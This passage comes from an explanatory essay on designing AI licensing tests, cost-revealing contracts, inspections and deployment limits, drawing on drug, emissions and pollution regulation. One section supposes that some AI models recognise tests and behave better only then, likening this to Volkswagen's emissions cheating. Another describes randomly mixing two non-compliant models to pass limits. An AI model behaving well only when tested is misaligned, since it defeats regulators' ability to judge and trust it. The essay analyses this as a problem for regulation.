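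| One trial with a stricter threshold | 0.5% | −$45 million | $0 | +$450 million |
| Success in either of two trials | 4.94% | −$1 million | +$444 million | +$4.9 billion |

The last rule is looser than the FDA's normal practice, but the agency approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one trial succeeded and another failed. The table also leaves out some things that discourage cheating. Insurers may refuse to pay much for a drug with weak evidence, patients may sue, and a company caught selling a placebo would lose its reputation.

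For AI, *C* may be the most awkward part of the condition. Only costs that a company can avoid by not applying will deter it. A developer has already paid for training by the time it submits a model, so even a $1 billion training run gives it no reason to hold back a model it knows is dangerous. The test itself may be cheap. If it costs the developer $1 million and approval is worth $10 billion, the false-pass rate must not exceed 0.01% if the test is to deter developers with dangerous models. A regulator could raise *C* by charging a large fee, and could spare good applicants most of the expense by refunding the fee to those that pass.

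### How many trials a test needs

Suppose the standard says that a model must fail less than once in 10,000 tasks, and the regulator approves a model only if it gets through the whole test without a failure. If a model fails each task with probability *p*, independently of the others, its chance of completing *n* tasks without failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. To keep this below *a*, the test needs about

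*n* = ln(1/*a*) / *p*

trials. The table applies this to an application that costs $50 million.

| Value of approval | Highest false-pass rate | Trials to rule out 1 failure in 10,000 | Trials to rule out 1 failure in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 5% | 30,000 | 3.0 million |
| $10 billion | 0.5% | 53,000 | 5.3 million |
| $100 billion | 0.05% | 76,000 | 7.6 million |

Making a test strict enough for a larger market takes fairly few extra trials, since each tenfold increase in value adds only 23,000 to the third column. But ruling out a failure rate a hundred times lower takes a hundred times as many trials. If each trial is a two-hour task for an AI agent and 100 sessions run at once, 53,000 trials take about 44 days, while 5.3 million take 12 years.

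Such a test will also reject many good models. A model that fails once in 100,000 tasks is ten times better than the standard, but it has a 41% chance of failing at least once in 53,000 trials. The regulator could allow one failure and lengthen the test to about 74,000 trials, which keeps the false-pass rate at 0.5% and reduces this model's chance of rejection to 17%.

Tests of this size usually miss rare catastrophic failures. A model that fails once in a million tasks will pass the 53,000-trial test 95% of the time. If customers give it ten million tasks a day, it will fail about ten times a day. That may be tolerable if a failure is a wrong answer about tax, but not if it is working instructions for a biological weapon. Drug trials have the same weakness. A side effect that occurs in one patient in 10,000 has only about a one in four chance of appearing in a trial of 3,000, so drug regulators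 keep collecting reports after approval.

The formula also relies on the optimistic assumption that trials are independent and resemble real use. A regulator learns much less from a thousand rewordings of the same question than from a thousand different questions. Attackers choose their questions deliberately, so a weakness that affects one question in a million may still be the first one a determined attacker finds. Nobody can run a trial in which failure means an actual catastrophe, so testers have to count something milder, such as an attempt to leave a sandbox, and guess how often it would lead to disaster. For the rarest failures, a regulator therefore needs other evidence, such as an inspection of the model's internal workings or a safety case.

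### Licences that grow with the evidence

A regulator could grant partial approval, such as letting a developer serve 10,000 customers after a small test and everyone after a large one. Bates and colleagues extend their condition to licences of this kind, in which the amount a company may earn rises with the strength of its evidence. The extended condition is that a bad applicant's expected earnings, across all the results it might get, must not exceed the cost of applying.

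An e-value is the natural way to measure evidence for this purpose. Ramdas and Wang (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, define it as a score that is never negative and averages at most one if the product is bad. A bad product can therefore score 20 or more at most one time in 20, since otherwise its average would be above one. If the regulator lets the company earn the cost of applying multiplied by the score, a company with a bad product at best breaks even on average. Ramdas and Wang add that when a regulator has more than two possible decisions, every rule that is guaranteed to control the risk must be based on e-values.

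For the test above, one such score measures how much better a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 explains the results than a rate of 1 in 10,000. The score starts at 1, rises by about 0.009% with each task completed without a failure, and is divided by ten with each failure. A model with no failures reaches a score of 10 after about 25,600 tasks and 100 after twice as many. A developer can continue the application after a failure, but needs about 25,600 more tasks without failure to make up for it.

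The regulator can then attach part of the licence to each level. A bad model has at most a one in ten chance of ever reaching a score of 10, so if the part attached to that level is worth $200 million, a bad applicant gets at most $20 million from it on average. The amounts in the last column below add up to $50 million, the cost of applying, so a company with a bad model can't expect to profit from applying.

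| Score | Tasks needed if there are no failures | Value of this stage | Most that a bad applicant can expect from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25,600 | $200 million | $20 million |
| 100 | 51,200 | $1 billion | $10 million |
| 1,000 | 76,700 | $20 billion | $20 million |

A single licence worth the same $21.2 billion would need about 60,500 tasks without a failure. The staged licence takes longer to reach its full value, but the developer can start earning much sooner.

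This budget rule comes from *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026), which studies companies that watch the results as they arrive and may stop whenever they like. Ordinary statistical tests work poorly here, because a company that checks repeatedly and stops at a good moment has several chances to be lucky. In the FDA table, approving a drug after success in either of two trials almost doubles a placebo's chance of passing for the same reason. Chugg and colleagues show that if the scores still average at most one no matter when the company stops, a bad applicant can't profit from any stopping strategy.

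Good applicants don't need complicated strategies to benefit. In simulations, patient applicants who followed simple fixed rules earned at least 98% of the best possible return. Applicants who followed one of those rules earned only 63% when they strongly preferred early rewards and the regulator held back most of the reward until the last stage. This may matter for AI developers, which are often in a hurry.

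In the staged version, companies keep what they have already earned, but an AI regulator would want to withdraw a licence if the model started to cause harm. Adding withdrawal would not weaken the deterrent, because it can only reduce what a bad applicant expects to earn. However, it could also discourage good developers who feared losing a licence by mistake.

All these calculations require the value of approval, which the developer knows better than the regulator. Bates and colleagues avoid the problem by letting each company propose its own licence, as long as a bad applicant would not profit from it. A company that has a good product and cares only about average profit will then choose an all-or-nothing test with a false-pass rate of exactly *C*/*V*, without the regulator learning *V*. But each licence limits what the company can earn, and the regulator has to enforce that limit. Otherwise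 a developer could claim that a model worth $10 billion was worth only $1 billion, take the easier test and keep the extra earnings. The FDA does not limit drug profits, and an AI regulator might find it easier to limit the number of users than to limit profits.

### Cautious and uncertain applicants

Most companies dislike risk, which helps the regulator. If a company that cares only about average profit has no reason to submit a bad product, a more cautious one has even less. Suppose a company has $100 million and judges a gamble by the logarithm of its final wealth, a standard way to represent caution. It will pay $50 million for a chance at $1 billion only if that chance is at least 23%. A company with $100 billion and the same attitude needs a chance of only about 5%, almost the same as a company that ignores risk. Caution therefore protects the regulator mainly from small companies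 and does little to deter the largest AI developers. It may also keep small companies with good products from applying.

Developers can also be unsure about their own models. Shi, Bates and Wainwright (2024), in *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents*, ask what a regulator can conclude from the fact that a company applied. Suppose that applying costs $50 million, approval is worth $1 billion and the false-pass rate is 1%. A company that thinks its product is almost certainly bad would expect to lose money, so one that applies must see at least a 4% chance that the product is good. This is weak reassurance by itself, but the test adds to it. For companies that ignore risk, Shi and colleagues show that the share of bad products among those approved is at most

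*a*(*V* − *C*) / ((1 − *a*)*C*).

In this example, that limit is 19%. It falls to 2% at a false-pass rate of 0.1%, but rises to 100% at 5%, the highest rate the original condition allows. A regulator that only just meets the condition therefore removes the profit from submitting a product the company knows is bad, but has no guarantee about the products it approves. Since AI developers often don't know how dangerous their models are, the regulator should aim for a false-pass rate well below *C*/*V*.

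*Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) gives an argument for looser tests, using a model in which companies choose the size of their trials. In the model, a company with an ineffective product always runs the smallest trial that the regulator allows. Once the test reaches a certain strictness, no company with an ineffective product applies. Making the test even stricter cannot reduce false passes further, but it keeps out effective products that would earn too little to justify a large trial.

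Hossain and colleagues estimate this threshold from rough public figures for cancer drugs, heart drugs and vaccines. They find that the customary threshold of 5% is about right for drugs with median revenue in each group. Heart drugs, for example, have a median fixed cost of $141 million and a median revenue of about $3.6 billion, a ratio of 4%. But for a cancer drug that earns about $5 billion, the critical threshold is between 10% and 20%.

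These results depend heavily on which costs count. The fixed costs include research and development, much of which a company has already paid for when it decides whether to run the final trials. If the fixed cost were instead the $50 million that Bates and colleagues assume for those trials, the limit for the median heart drug would be 1.4% rather than 4%. An AI regulator that counted the cost of training already paid for would make the same mistake on a larger scale.

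Hossain and colleagues also warn against judging a test only by the products submitted to it. When a regulator relaxes the threshold, companies whose products are only slightly better than the standard start to apply. Many of them fail, so the share of good products rejected among those submitted can rise even though more good products reach the market overall.

### Passing by mixing two bad models

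Regulators usually set more than one limit. Suppose an AI service may fail at most 6% of tests for dangerous chemistry advice and 6% of tests for dangerous hacking advice. Model A fails 10% of the chemistry tests and none of the hacking tests, and model B does the reverse, so neither complies. But if the developer sends each query to A or B at random, with equal probability, the service fails 5% of each set and passes.

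*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) proves that no licensing scheme of the kind described above can handle such a rule perfectly. A perfect scheme would make every non-compliant provider stay out and give every compliant provider a reason to enter. This is possible only if any random mixture of non-compliant systems is also non-compliant. The set of results that the rule forbids must then be a credal set, a set of probability distributions that contains all its mixtures and its own boundary.

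To see why, suppose that entry costs $50 million and that the best available licence would earn model A $48 million on average and model B $46 million. Both stay out. The mixed service behaves like A half the time and like B the other half, so no licence can earn it more than $47 million on average, and it stays out too, although it meets both limits. Any licence generous enough to attract the mixed service would also be profitable for A or B.

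The regulator can change the rule, but any change has a drawback. It could require the two failure rates to add up to less than 6%. This would keep out A, B and every mixture of them, but also a single model that fails 4% of one test and 3% of the other, which the original rule allowed. Or it could let the two rates add up to as much as 12%, which would keep every compliant model in the market but also admit model A. Singh and colleagues describe both kinds of change, one that forbids more than the regulator wanted to and one that replaces the rule with a substitute. The problem doesn't arise when the rule limits a single average, such as one failure rate.

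Singh and colleagues regard mixing as a way around the rule, because the developer gets a licence without improving either model. But mixing could reasonably be called compliance if the limits exist to reduce the total amount of dangerous advice. The mixed service gives no more of it than a single model that fails 5% of both tests, and users have no reason to prefer one over the other.

Mixing models looks more like evasion if somebody can choose between them. If the developer assigns each customer permanently to one model, half of the customers get model A, which fails 10% of the time on chemistry, and an attacker can keep opening accounts until he gets it. Someone who steals model A also gets a model that never met the standard. The developer could instead have sent chemistry questions to B and hacking questions to A, which would have reduced both failure rates to zero. A developer that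 mixes its models at random when it could sort the queries is probably more interested in meeting the limits than in safety.

A regulator that cares about the individual models should therefore set limits for each one and demand enough access to test them separately. The theorem applies to regulators that see only the results of the whole service and so cannot distinguish a random mixture of models from a single model with the same failure rates.

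Singh and colleagues tested their ideas in three small experiments. In the first, a simulated regulator banned three patterns of results, and a provider mixed all three equally. A regulator that compared the mixture with each banned pattern separately licensed the provider, while one that also banned mixtures of them did not.

The second experiment used a standard set of bird photographs in which 95% of the water birds in the training data appear against water. An ordinary image classifier tends to rely on the background, so it makes mistakes when a water bird is on land. The researchers compared an ordinary classifier with one trained to do well on these difficult combinations. The entry fee was 15 units, and a licence could be worth at most 250. The better classifier earned the maximum, while the ordinary one never earned back its fee. However, the researchers built the set of banned results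 from the ordinary classifier itself, mixed with random guessing. The experiment shows that the scheme can work when the regulator already knows what bad behaviour looks like, which is rarely true of a new frontier model.

The third experiment simulated a limit of 0.6 on a model's fairness gap between two groups. The regulator used a simpler measure that tends to overstate the gap. The test still protected against non-compliant providers but discouraged some that complied by a small margin. Providers with a gap of 0.5 might stay out, while those with a gap of 0.45 took part.

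None of the experiments involved a language model or a real company. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their results assume rational providers that maximise average profit, and that making providers pay to prove compliance could strengthen the largest companies.

### Where the comparison with drugs fails

AI developers change their models, instructions and safety filters all the time, whereas a drug company can't change the compound in an approved pill without asking the regulator again. If a developer updates its model every month, and each update has a 2% chance of pushing the failure rate above the limit, there is about a 22% chance that at least one update will do so within a year. Fully testing every update would be slow and expensive, but exempting small updates would let a developer gradually turn an approved model into a very different one. The staged licences don't solve this,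 because they accumulate evidence about one fixed product, and the regulator can't simply add the results for a new version to those for the old one.

Test conditions also differ from real use more for AI models than for drugs. Patients in a drug trial may be younger or healthier than later patients, but people who attack AI models study the tests and look for ways around the safeguards. Customers also connect models to new tools and give them tasks that the testers never considered. A false-pass rate of 0.5% is the chance of being misled about the tasks in the test. If dangerous situations are a hundred times more common in use than in the test, a model that passed fairly can still fail far more often than the standard allows.

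Some models can also recognise when they are being tested, and may behave better then than in ordinary use. A pass is then much weaker evidence that a model is safe. Suppose that 10% of bad models behave well whenever someone tests them. A test that would otherwise pass 0.5% of bad models now passes that 10% plus 0.5% of the remaining 90%, or 10.45%. If approval is worth $10 billion, a company with a bad model can expect to gain about $1 billion from a $50 million application. Adding more trials will not catch the models that behave well whenever they are tested.

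The regulator also learns less from each approval when some bad models behave well only in tests. If one in five submitted models is bad, and good models pass 80% of the time, a model that passes would normally have a 0.16% chance of being bad. If 10% of bad models behave well only in tests, that chance is 3.2%, or 20 times higher.

In the best-known precedent, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States from 2009 with software that detected official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. A stricter laboratory limit would not have exposed them, because the cars were at their cleanest in the laboratory. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving cars on the road with portable measuring equipment, and published their results in 2014.

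For more than a year, Volkswagen blamed technical faults. It admitted the deception in September 2015, after American regulators threatened to withhold approval of its next diesel models. The company acknowledged that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software, and the scandal cost it more than $30 billion. The regulators had leverage because Volkswagen needed a new approval every year. A developer that regularly releases new models would be in a similar position.

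Volkswagen knew that its test results were worthless because its engineers had deliberately written software to cheat the test. An AI developer may not know that its model behaves differently in tests, and in that case neither the threat of a fine nor a high application cost would stop it from applying. The regulator would have to look for the difference itself. After the scandal, the EU added emissions tests on public roads. The equivalent for AI is to examine a random sample of records of what a model does for real customers and compare the failure rate with the one in the test. But the developer holds those records, and many contain private conversations.

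## Finding out what safety measures cost

The pass mark for a licensing test should depend partly on what developers must spend to reach it. Suppose a safeguard would prevent €20 million of expected harm a year. It is worth requiring if it costs €5 million a year, but not if it costs €50 million, because the same money could prevent more harm elsewhere. The developer's engineers may have a good idea of the cost, but the regulator usually doesn't, so a developer that dislikes the safeguard could avoid the requirement just by claiming that it costs more than €20 million a year.

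### Why developers' estimates lean one way or the other

A company that hopes to stop or weaken a rule gains from a high estimate of its cost. Early industry estimates of the cost of cutting sulphur dioxide under a 1990 US law were as high as $1,500 per ton. By the end of the decade, a permit to emit a ton traded for about $150 (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999, *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*). Companies may have overestimated without meaning to, since they may find some savings only once they start complying.

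People who want approval for a project have the opposite incentive, which is to understate its costs. Robert Moses, who built much of New York's infrastructure, is said to have done this routinely, then asked for more money once construction was under way. An AI developer seeking permission to release a model could similarly promise that close monitoring of its users will be cheap, then ask for relief once it has to pay for the monitoring.

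The form of a rule can affect whether companies want the regulator to overestimate or underestimate their costs. Harrington and colleagues cite a 1977 argument by the economist Evan Kwerel about two ways to control pollution. If the regulator plans to charge a fee for each ton, companies want it to believe that cleaning up is cheap, so that a low fee seems sufficient. If it plans to issue a limited number of tradable permits, they want it to believe that cleaning up is expensive, so that it issues more of them.

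A company may also welcome a rule that hurts its competitors more than itself. The chemical company DuPont owned patents on promising substitutes for CFCs, gases that damage the ozone layer, and may have seen the phase-out of CFCs as a chance to gain market share. A frontier developer with unusually cheap safeguards could have the same reason to understate what a rule would cost the industry.

### Forecast and actual costs in other industries

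Regulators have forecast the cost of rules for decades, and researchers have checked some of those forecasts. *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared forecasts for 28 rules with later estimates of what the rules had cost. Most of the rules came from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules, too low for only 3, and roughly right for the other 11, which usually meant within 25%.

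The forecasts of unit cost, such as the cost per factory, were better. For EPA and OSHA rules they were often accurate, and the wrong ones were too high about as often as too low. Forecasts of total cost were wrong more often because the agencies misjudged how much a rule would change what businesses did. If an agency expects 100 factories to spend $200,000 each, it forecasts a total of $20 million. If 40 of them ignore the rule, the total is $12 million, even though the forecast per factory was correct. A low total can therefore mean that the rule prevented less pollution than the agency expected.

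Rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable permits, were an exception. Their unit costs were consistently lower than forecast, and unexpected innovation seems to have been an important reason. A company that can sell its spare permits has a motive to keep looking for cheaper methods.

These were government forecasts, and industry forecasts have a worse record. In *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?*, Simpson (2011) describes a 1997 study by Hart Hodges of industry estimates for 12 environmental and workplace rules. He also describes a 2005 review by the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which found government forecasts much more evenly balanced.

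| Study | Whose forecasts | Rules compared | Too high | Too low | About right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrington and colleagues, 2000 | Government agencies | 28 | 14 | 3 | 11 |
| OMB, 2005 | Government agencies | 40 | 16 | 12 | 12 |
| Hodges, 1997 | Mainly industry | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

In 11 of Hodges's 12 cases, the estimate was more than double the later cost. But his sample is small, and all three studies used whichever rules they could find data for. The studies also overlap, since OMB took nine of its cases from Harrington and colleagues.

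Simpson, an economist at the EPA, argues that such counts don't prove bias. Suppose a rule has an 80% chance of costing $60 million and a 20% chance of costing $260 million. An unbiased forecast is the average, $100 million, which will be too high four times out of five. Averaging the ratio of forecast to actual cost can also mislead. If a rule is equally likely to cost $50 million or $150 million, an unbiased forecast of $100 million is either 2 times or 0.67 times the actual cost, and those ratios average 1.33.

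When Simpson ran a test that avoids both problems on 18 pairs of forecasts and outcomes, he could not reject the hypothesis that the forecasts were unbiased, though with so few pairs the test could easily have missed a real bias. He was more concerned about how inaccurate the forecasts were. Morgenstern (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, later made 34 comparisons and found only a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits. An AI regulator therefore has good reason to distrust a high estimate from a developer that opposes a rule, but halving every estimate would also be a guess.

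Checking costs afterwards is also hard. In a 2014 report on four case studies, EPA found it difficult to separate what companies had spent on required pollution controls from their other investments at the time. In *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton reviewed research on 13 significant EPA rules and found that only a few of the studies provided information about total cost. Morgan and Pasurka could check the cost forecast for a 1995 rule on waste incinerators because they found survey data on individual plants.

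AI developers will have the same trouble separating safety spending from other spending. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably may be both a safety measure and a product improvement. A regulator that wants usable figures should ask developers to record staff time, computing power and delays for each required measure, starting before the rule applies.

Costs can also move between companies. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) presents a model in which a weak safety standard that covers only the firms adapting a general-purpose AI model can lead its developer to spend less on safety. The adapting firms then have to make up the difference. A regulator that looked only at the adapting firms' accounts would see safety spending rise, even though the final product could be less safe than before.

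### What some AI safeguards have cost

Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers" are separate models that screen users' messages to Claude and its replies, mainly to block help with dangerous weapons. In early 2025 the company reported that they raised the computing power needed to run Claude by 23.7% and, on a sample of 5,000 conversations, increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points. In January 2026 it said a redesigned version raised the computing power needed by only about 1%.

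Suppose a developer spends $1 billion a year running its models. The 2025 figure implies a cost of about $237 million a year, and the 2026 figure about $10 million. A regulator that had rejected a rule because of the first figure would have relied on a number that was out of date within a year. Unexpected innovation had a similar effect on the forecasts for pollution rules.

Anthropic measured its own system and has an interest in a low figure, because it sells a model with these safeguards and a low figure makes it harder for competitors to say that they can't afford similar ones. An outsider with enough access could check the figures by running the model with and without the classifiers. But another developer's costs could differ, and the percentages leave out the researchers' time.

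The price of checking safety is also partly known. A moderate audit costs an estimated $1 million or more, and the Hugging Face investigation used $400,000 worth of model access. Neither figure includes the time of the developer's staff or the income the developer loses when a safety measure delays a release. Developers are likely to complain most about the lost income.

### A menu of safety levels and payments

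A regulator that can't verify a cost can offer the developer a menu of contracts and learn about the cost from the one it chooses. David Baron and Roger Myerson showed in 1982 how to design such a menu for a monopoly with unknown costs. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole later extended the approach to cases where the regulator can see a company's spending but not its effort to keep costs down.

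Suppose a developer must spend *cs*²/2 million euros to reach safety level *s*, where *c* is 1 for a low-cost developer and 2 for a high-cost one. The regulator considers both types equally likely. It values safety level *s* at 10*s* million euros and wants to maximize that value minus its payment to the developer.

If the regulator knew *c*, it would raise the safety level until one more unit cost as much as it was worth. An extra unit costs about *cs*, so the best level is 10/*c*. The regulator would ask the low-cost developer for level 10 and pay its cost of €50 million, and ask the high-cost developer for level 5 and pay €25 million. Its net gain would be €50 million with the low-cost developer and €25 million with the high-cost one, an average of €37.5 million.

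When the regulator doesn't know *c* and offers both options, the low-cost developer does better by posing as high-cost. It collects €25 million for level 5, spends €12.5 million, and keeps the rest. The regulator could prevent this by raising the payment for level 10 to €62.5 million, which would make honesty just as profitable. The regulator's average gain would then be €31.3 million.

It can do better by making the high-cost option less attractive to an impostor. Let *x* be the safety level in that option. The regulator must pay *x*² for it, because that is what it costs the high-cost developer. An impostor would spend only *x*²/2 and keep the other *x*²/2, so the regulator has to leave the low-cost developer that much profit for choosing level 10. Its average gain is

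½(50 − *x*²/2) + ½(10*x* − *x*²),

which is highest when *x* = 10/3, or about 3.3.

| | Regulator knows the cost | Best menu if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Low-cost developer: safety level | 10 | 10 |
| Low-cost developer: payment | €50 million | €55.6 million |
| Low-cost developer: profit | €0 | €5.6 million |
| High-cost developer: safety level | 5 | 3.3 |
| High-cost developer: payment | €25 million | €11.1 million |
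| High-cost developer: profit | €0 | €0 |
| Regulator's average net gain | €37.5 million | €33.3 million |

The regulator learns the developer's cost from the option the developer chooses, but in exchange it leaves the low-cost developer an information rent of €5.6 million and accepts a third less safety from the high-cost developer than it would want if it knew the cost. The menu is still much better than a single offer. If the regulator offered everyone €25 million for level 5, both kinds of developer would accept, and the regulator's net gain would be only €25 million.

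A safety regulator may be unwilling to let a high-cost developer do less, since that developer's model could be just as dangerous as any other. The regulator can instead set a minimum of level 5 for every developer and pay the larger rent of €12.5 million. In the example, this reduces its average gain by only about €2 million compared with the best menu, which may be a reasonable price for a firm minimum.

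### Rewards other than money

Few governments would want to pay a leading AI company to be careful, but a fee with discounts creates the same incentives without spending public money. Suppose every developer owes €60 million a year for access to the market, less the payment in the menu. The low-cost developer, at level 10, then pays €4.4 million, and the high-cost developer, at level 3.3, pays €48.9 million. Including safety costs, the low-cost developer spends €54.4 million in total and the high-cost developer €60 million. Each will stay as long as access is worth more to it than its total spending.

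The regulator could also reward developers with earlier release dates. If each month is worth €10 million to a developer, the menu's payment for level 10 is equivalent to releasing about 5.6 months earlier, and the payment for level 3.3 to about 1.1 months. However, developers know what a month is worth to them better than the regulator does, so the regulator would have another unknown to estimate. Earlier release also leaves outsiders less time to find out whether the model is as safe as the developer promised.

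Lighter inspection is the riskiest reward for promising a high safety level. A low-cost developer that promises level 10 but delivers level 5 saves €37.5 million, so regulators most need to check the developers that promise the highest levels. A regulator could safely relax routine paperwork for these developers, but not the tests that measure their safety level.

### Why the scheme is weaker for AI

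The best menu depends on the odds that a developer has low costs, and in the same example it changes a lot as those odds change. A regulator of thousands of factories can estimate the odds from past data, but an AI regulator may have only five or six frontier developers to learn from.

| Chance that the developer is low-cost | Safety level asked of a high-cost developer | Rent for a low-cost developer | Regulator's average loss from not knowing |
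|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.7 | €11.2 million | €1.2 million |
| 50% | 3.3 | €5.6 million | €4.2 million |
| 90% | 0.9 | €0.4 million | €2.0 million |

A regulator that is 90% sure it faces a low-cost developer asks almost nothing of a high-cost one. If the regulator is wrong about the odds, several powerful models may end up with hardly any safeguards, which is another reason to set a minimum.

Developers also deal with the same regulator every year. Suppose a low-cost developer reveals its costs in the first year and earns a profit of €5.6 million. In the second year the regulator pays it €50 million for level 10, which only covers its costs. If the developer instead poses as high-cost in the first year, it earns the same €5.6 million. If the regulator believes the developer, it will offer €25 million for level 5 in the second year, which gives the developer another €12.5 million in profit.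 Economists call this incentive to hide low costs the ratchet effect. A regulator can avoid it by committing to one menu for several years, but may not want to because AI changes so quickly.

Having so few developers also makes collusion easier. Under the menu, a low-cost developer earns the same whichever option it picks, so a group of them could all choose the high-cost option without losing money. The regulator would conclude that safety is expensive and make more generous offers next time. Paying slightly more for level 10 would give each developer a reason to choose it instead of colluding, though this might not be enough if they expect to gain from collusion for years.

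Safety is also hard to measure, and under the menu the regulator pays for measured safety. If its tests can't distinguish level 7 from level 10, a high-cost developer can spend €49 million to deliver level 7, claim €55.6 million and keep the difference. A low-cost developer can do the same for €24.5 million. Both choose the option meant for low-cost developers, so the regulator learns nothing about their costs. It gets only level 7 from each, and its net gain falls to €14.4 million, less than it would gain by offering every developer €25 million for level 5, if it could verify that level.

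### Permits that punish both kinds of lie

Kwerel's scheme, from the same 1977 paper, gives companies reasons to exaggerate and to understate their clean-up costs that cancel out. The regulator asks companies for these costs and uses the answers to decide how many tradable pollution permits to sell. It also promises to buy back unused permits at a fixed price equal to the harm that one more ton of pollution would do.

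Suppose an industry emits 100 tons. Removing the first ton costs €1, the second €2, and so on. When total emissions are *x* tons, the last ton does €*x* of harm. If the industry reports its costs honestly, the regulator sells permits for 50 tons, because at that level removing another ton costs as much as the harm it prevents.

| What companies report | Permits sold | Buy-back price | Market price of a permit | Industry's total cost |
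|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 50 | €50 | €50 | €3,750 |
| Costs 50% too high | 60 | €60 | €60 | €4,200 |
| Costs 50% too low | 33.3 | €33.3 | €66.7 | €4,440 |

If the companies exaggerate their costs, they get more permits, but they also raise the price at which the government buys permits back. Nobody will sell a permit to another company for less than that, so every permit becomes more expensive. Understating costs also raises the price of permits, because it creates a shortage. The companies therefore do best by telling the truth, and the regulator doesn't have to pay them extra to do so.

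The scheme assumes that companies compete for permits. If a few of them colluded, they could exaggerate their costs, buy permits cheaply and sell them back to the government at the high price. The scheme also requires a standard unit for permits to cover. A ton of sulphur dioxide is much the same whoever emits it, but danger from AI has no comparable unit. A regulator could issue permits for computing power, which can be measured, but a careless developer would then need no more permits than a careful one using the same amount.

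### Rewarding the safer of two models

*Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) proposes making developers compete on safety. The regulator sets a minimum level of compliance and rejects any model below it. It then pairs the remaining models at random and rewards the developer of the more compliant model in each pair with, for example, a tax credit or faster approval. This is an all-pay auction, because the losers don't get back what they spent on compliance.

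Developers spend just enough to pass a plain minimum standard, but a premium gives them a reason to spend more. Suppose the minimum costs €10 million to reach, and developers value the premium at anything from zero to €20 million, with every value equally likely. By the formula Bornstein and colleagues derive, a developer that values the premium at €10 million spends €12.5 million, and one that values it at €20 million spends €20 million.

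In their calculations, the auction raised spending on compliance by up to 20% and participation by up to 15%, compared with a minimum standard without a premium. These results depend on assumed distributions of how much developers value approval. It's not surprising that a reward increases effort, and the comparison doesn't subtract what the reward costs the regulator.

The auction also does little to reveal safety costs. Bornstein and colleagues assume that every developer pays the same price for a given level of compliance and that only the value of approval is private. They tested whether more compliance costs more, using image classifiers that predict a person's gender. As the minority group's share of the training data rose from 5% to 50%, an error measure that compares groups fell from 22.6 to 9.4. But they used this share as a stand-in for cost and did not estimate the cost of collecting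 the data.

### Random inspections on a limited budget

A regulator can also set its inspections without knowing the exact cost of safety measures. *Contract Design With Safety Inspections* (Fallah and Jordan, 2023) models a company that decides whether to follow a safety protocol. If the company skips the protocol, it loses its reward when an inspector catches it or an accident happens.

Suppose access to the market is worth €100 million a year, following the protocol costs €10 million, and skipping it carries a 2% chance of an accident. A company that follows the protocol keeps €90 million. One that skips it keeps €98 million on average if nobody inspects. The regulator must therefore inspect with a probability of at least 1 − 90/98, or about 8%. If the protocol costs €20 million, the minimum probability rises to 1 − 80/98, or about 18%.

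A regulator that knows only that the cost is between €10 million and €20 million can inspect at the rate needed for €20 million. For five developers, that means slightly less than one inspection a year in total. The rate is low because a company that fails loses the whole €100 million. If the penalty were only €30 million and accidents were too rare to matter, a €20 million protocol would require inspecting each developer two years out of three.

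Fallah and Jordan find that inspections don't always have to increase when safety becomes more expensive, because the regulator can raise the reward instead. If the protocol costs €20 million but the reward is €250 million, an inspection probability of about 6% is enough. Rewards alone work badly when accidents are rare. Without inspections, a company with a 2% accident risk would need a €500 million reward to follow a €10 million protocol.

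When several companies share a limited inspection budget, the regulator may do best by ignoring those that are expensive to inspect, even if the companies are otherwise identical. Companies then have a reason to make inspection difficult. An AI developer could do this by keeping poor logs or insisting that inspectors work only at its offices. The regulator could charge each developer for its own inspections, as New York's Department of Financial Services does with banks. Obstruction would then cost the developer money instead of reducing inspections elsewhere.

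### Limits when the developer is still learning

All these schemes assume that the regulator can describe what it doesn't know, such as whether a cost is €10 million or €20 million. With a new kind of AI model, it may not know what the developer will learn, how quickly, or whether anyone can learn it in time. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) look for the rule with the best worst-case result across everything the developer might learn. They find that the regulator should charge a fixed fee and set a hard limit on how far development or deployment may go.

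Suppose a developer expects a profit of 10*l* − *l*²/2, in millions of euros, from deploying a model to *l* million users. Everyone else expects to gain 2*l* − *l*²/2, after subtracting possible harms. The developer would choose 10 million users, and the public would prefer 2 million. The combined gain, 12*l* − *l*², is highest at 6 million, so the regulator sets the limit there and charges a fee of €42 million, the developer's expected profit at that limit.

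The limit is higher than the public would choose for itself because the fee compensates the public. A regulator that cares more about safety than revenue should set a lower limit. If it values a euro of revenue only a tenth as much as a euro of harm avoided, the best limit in the example falls to about 2.7 million users, with a fee of about €23.6 million.

Below the limit, adding users costs the developer nothing extra in fees, so it is free to react to bad news. Because the developer always wants more deployment than the public does, the public would also want to stop whenever bad news makes the developer stop. The limit protects against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism, in which a developer may become confident enough to continue after months without a disaster, although the public would still want it to stop. Without a hard limit, the public's worst-case losses can grow without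 bound, even if the regulator taxes each step.

The regulator can raise the limit only as it learns more about the model. Test results it has verified can be enough, but a developer's assurance that its internal tests went well is not. For instance, the regulator might allow 3 million users at first and 10 million after its own testers have examined the model and the records of its use. A regulator without such testers would have to keep the limit low even for a safe model, because it could not tell that model from a dangerous one.

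## Making developers prove safety or bear the loss

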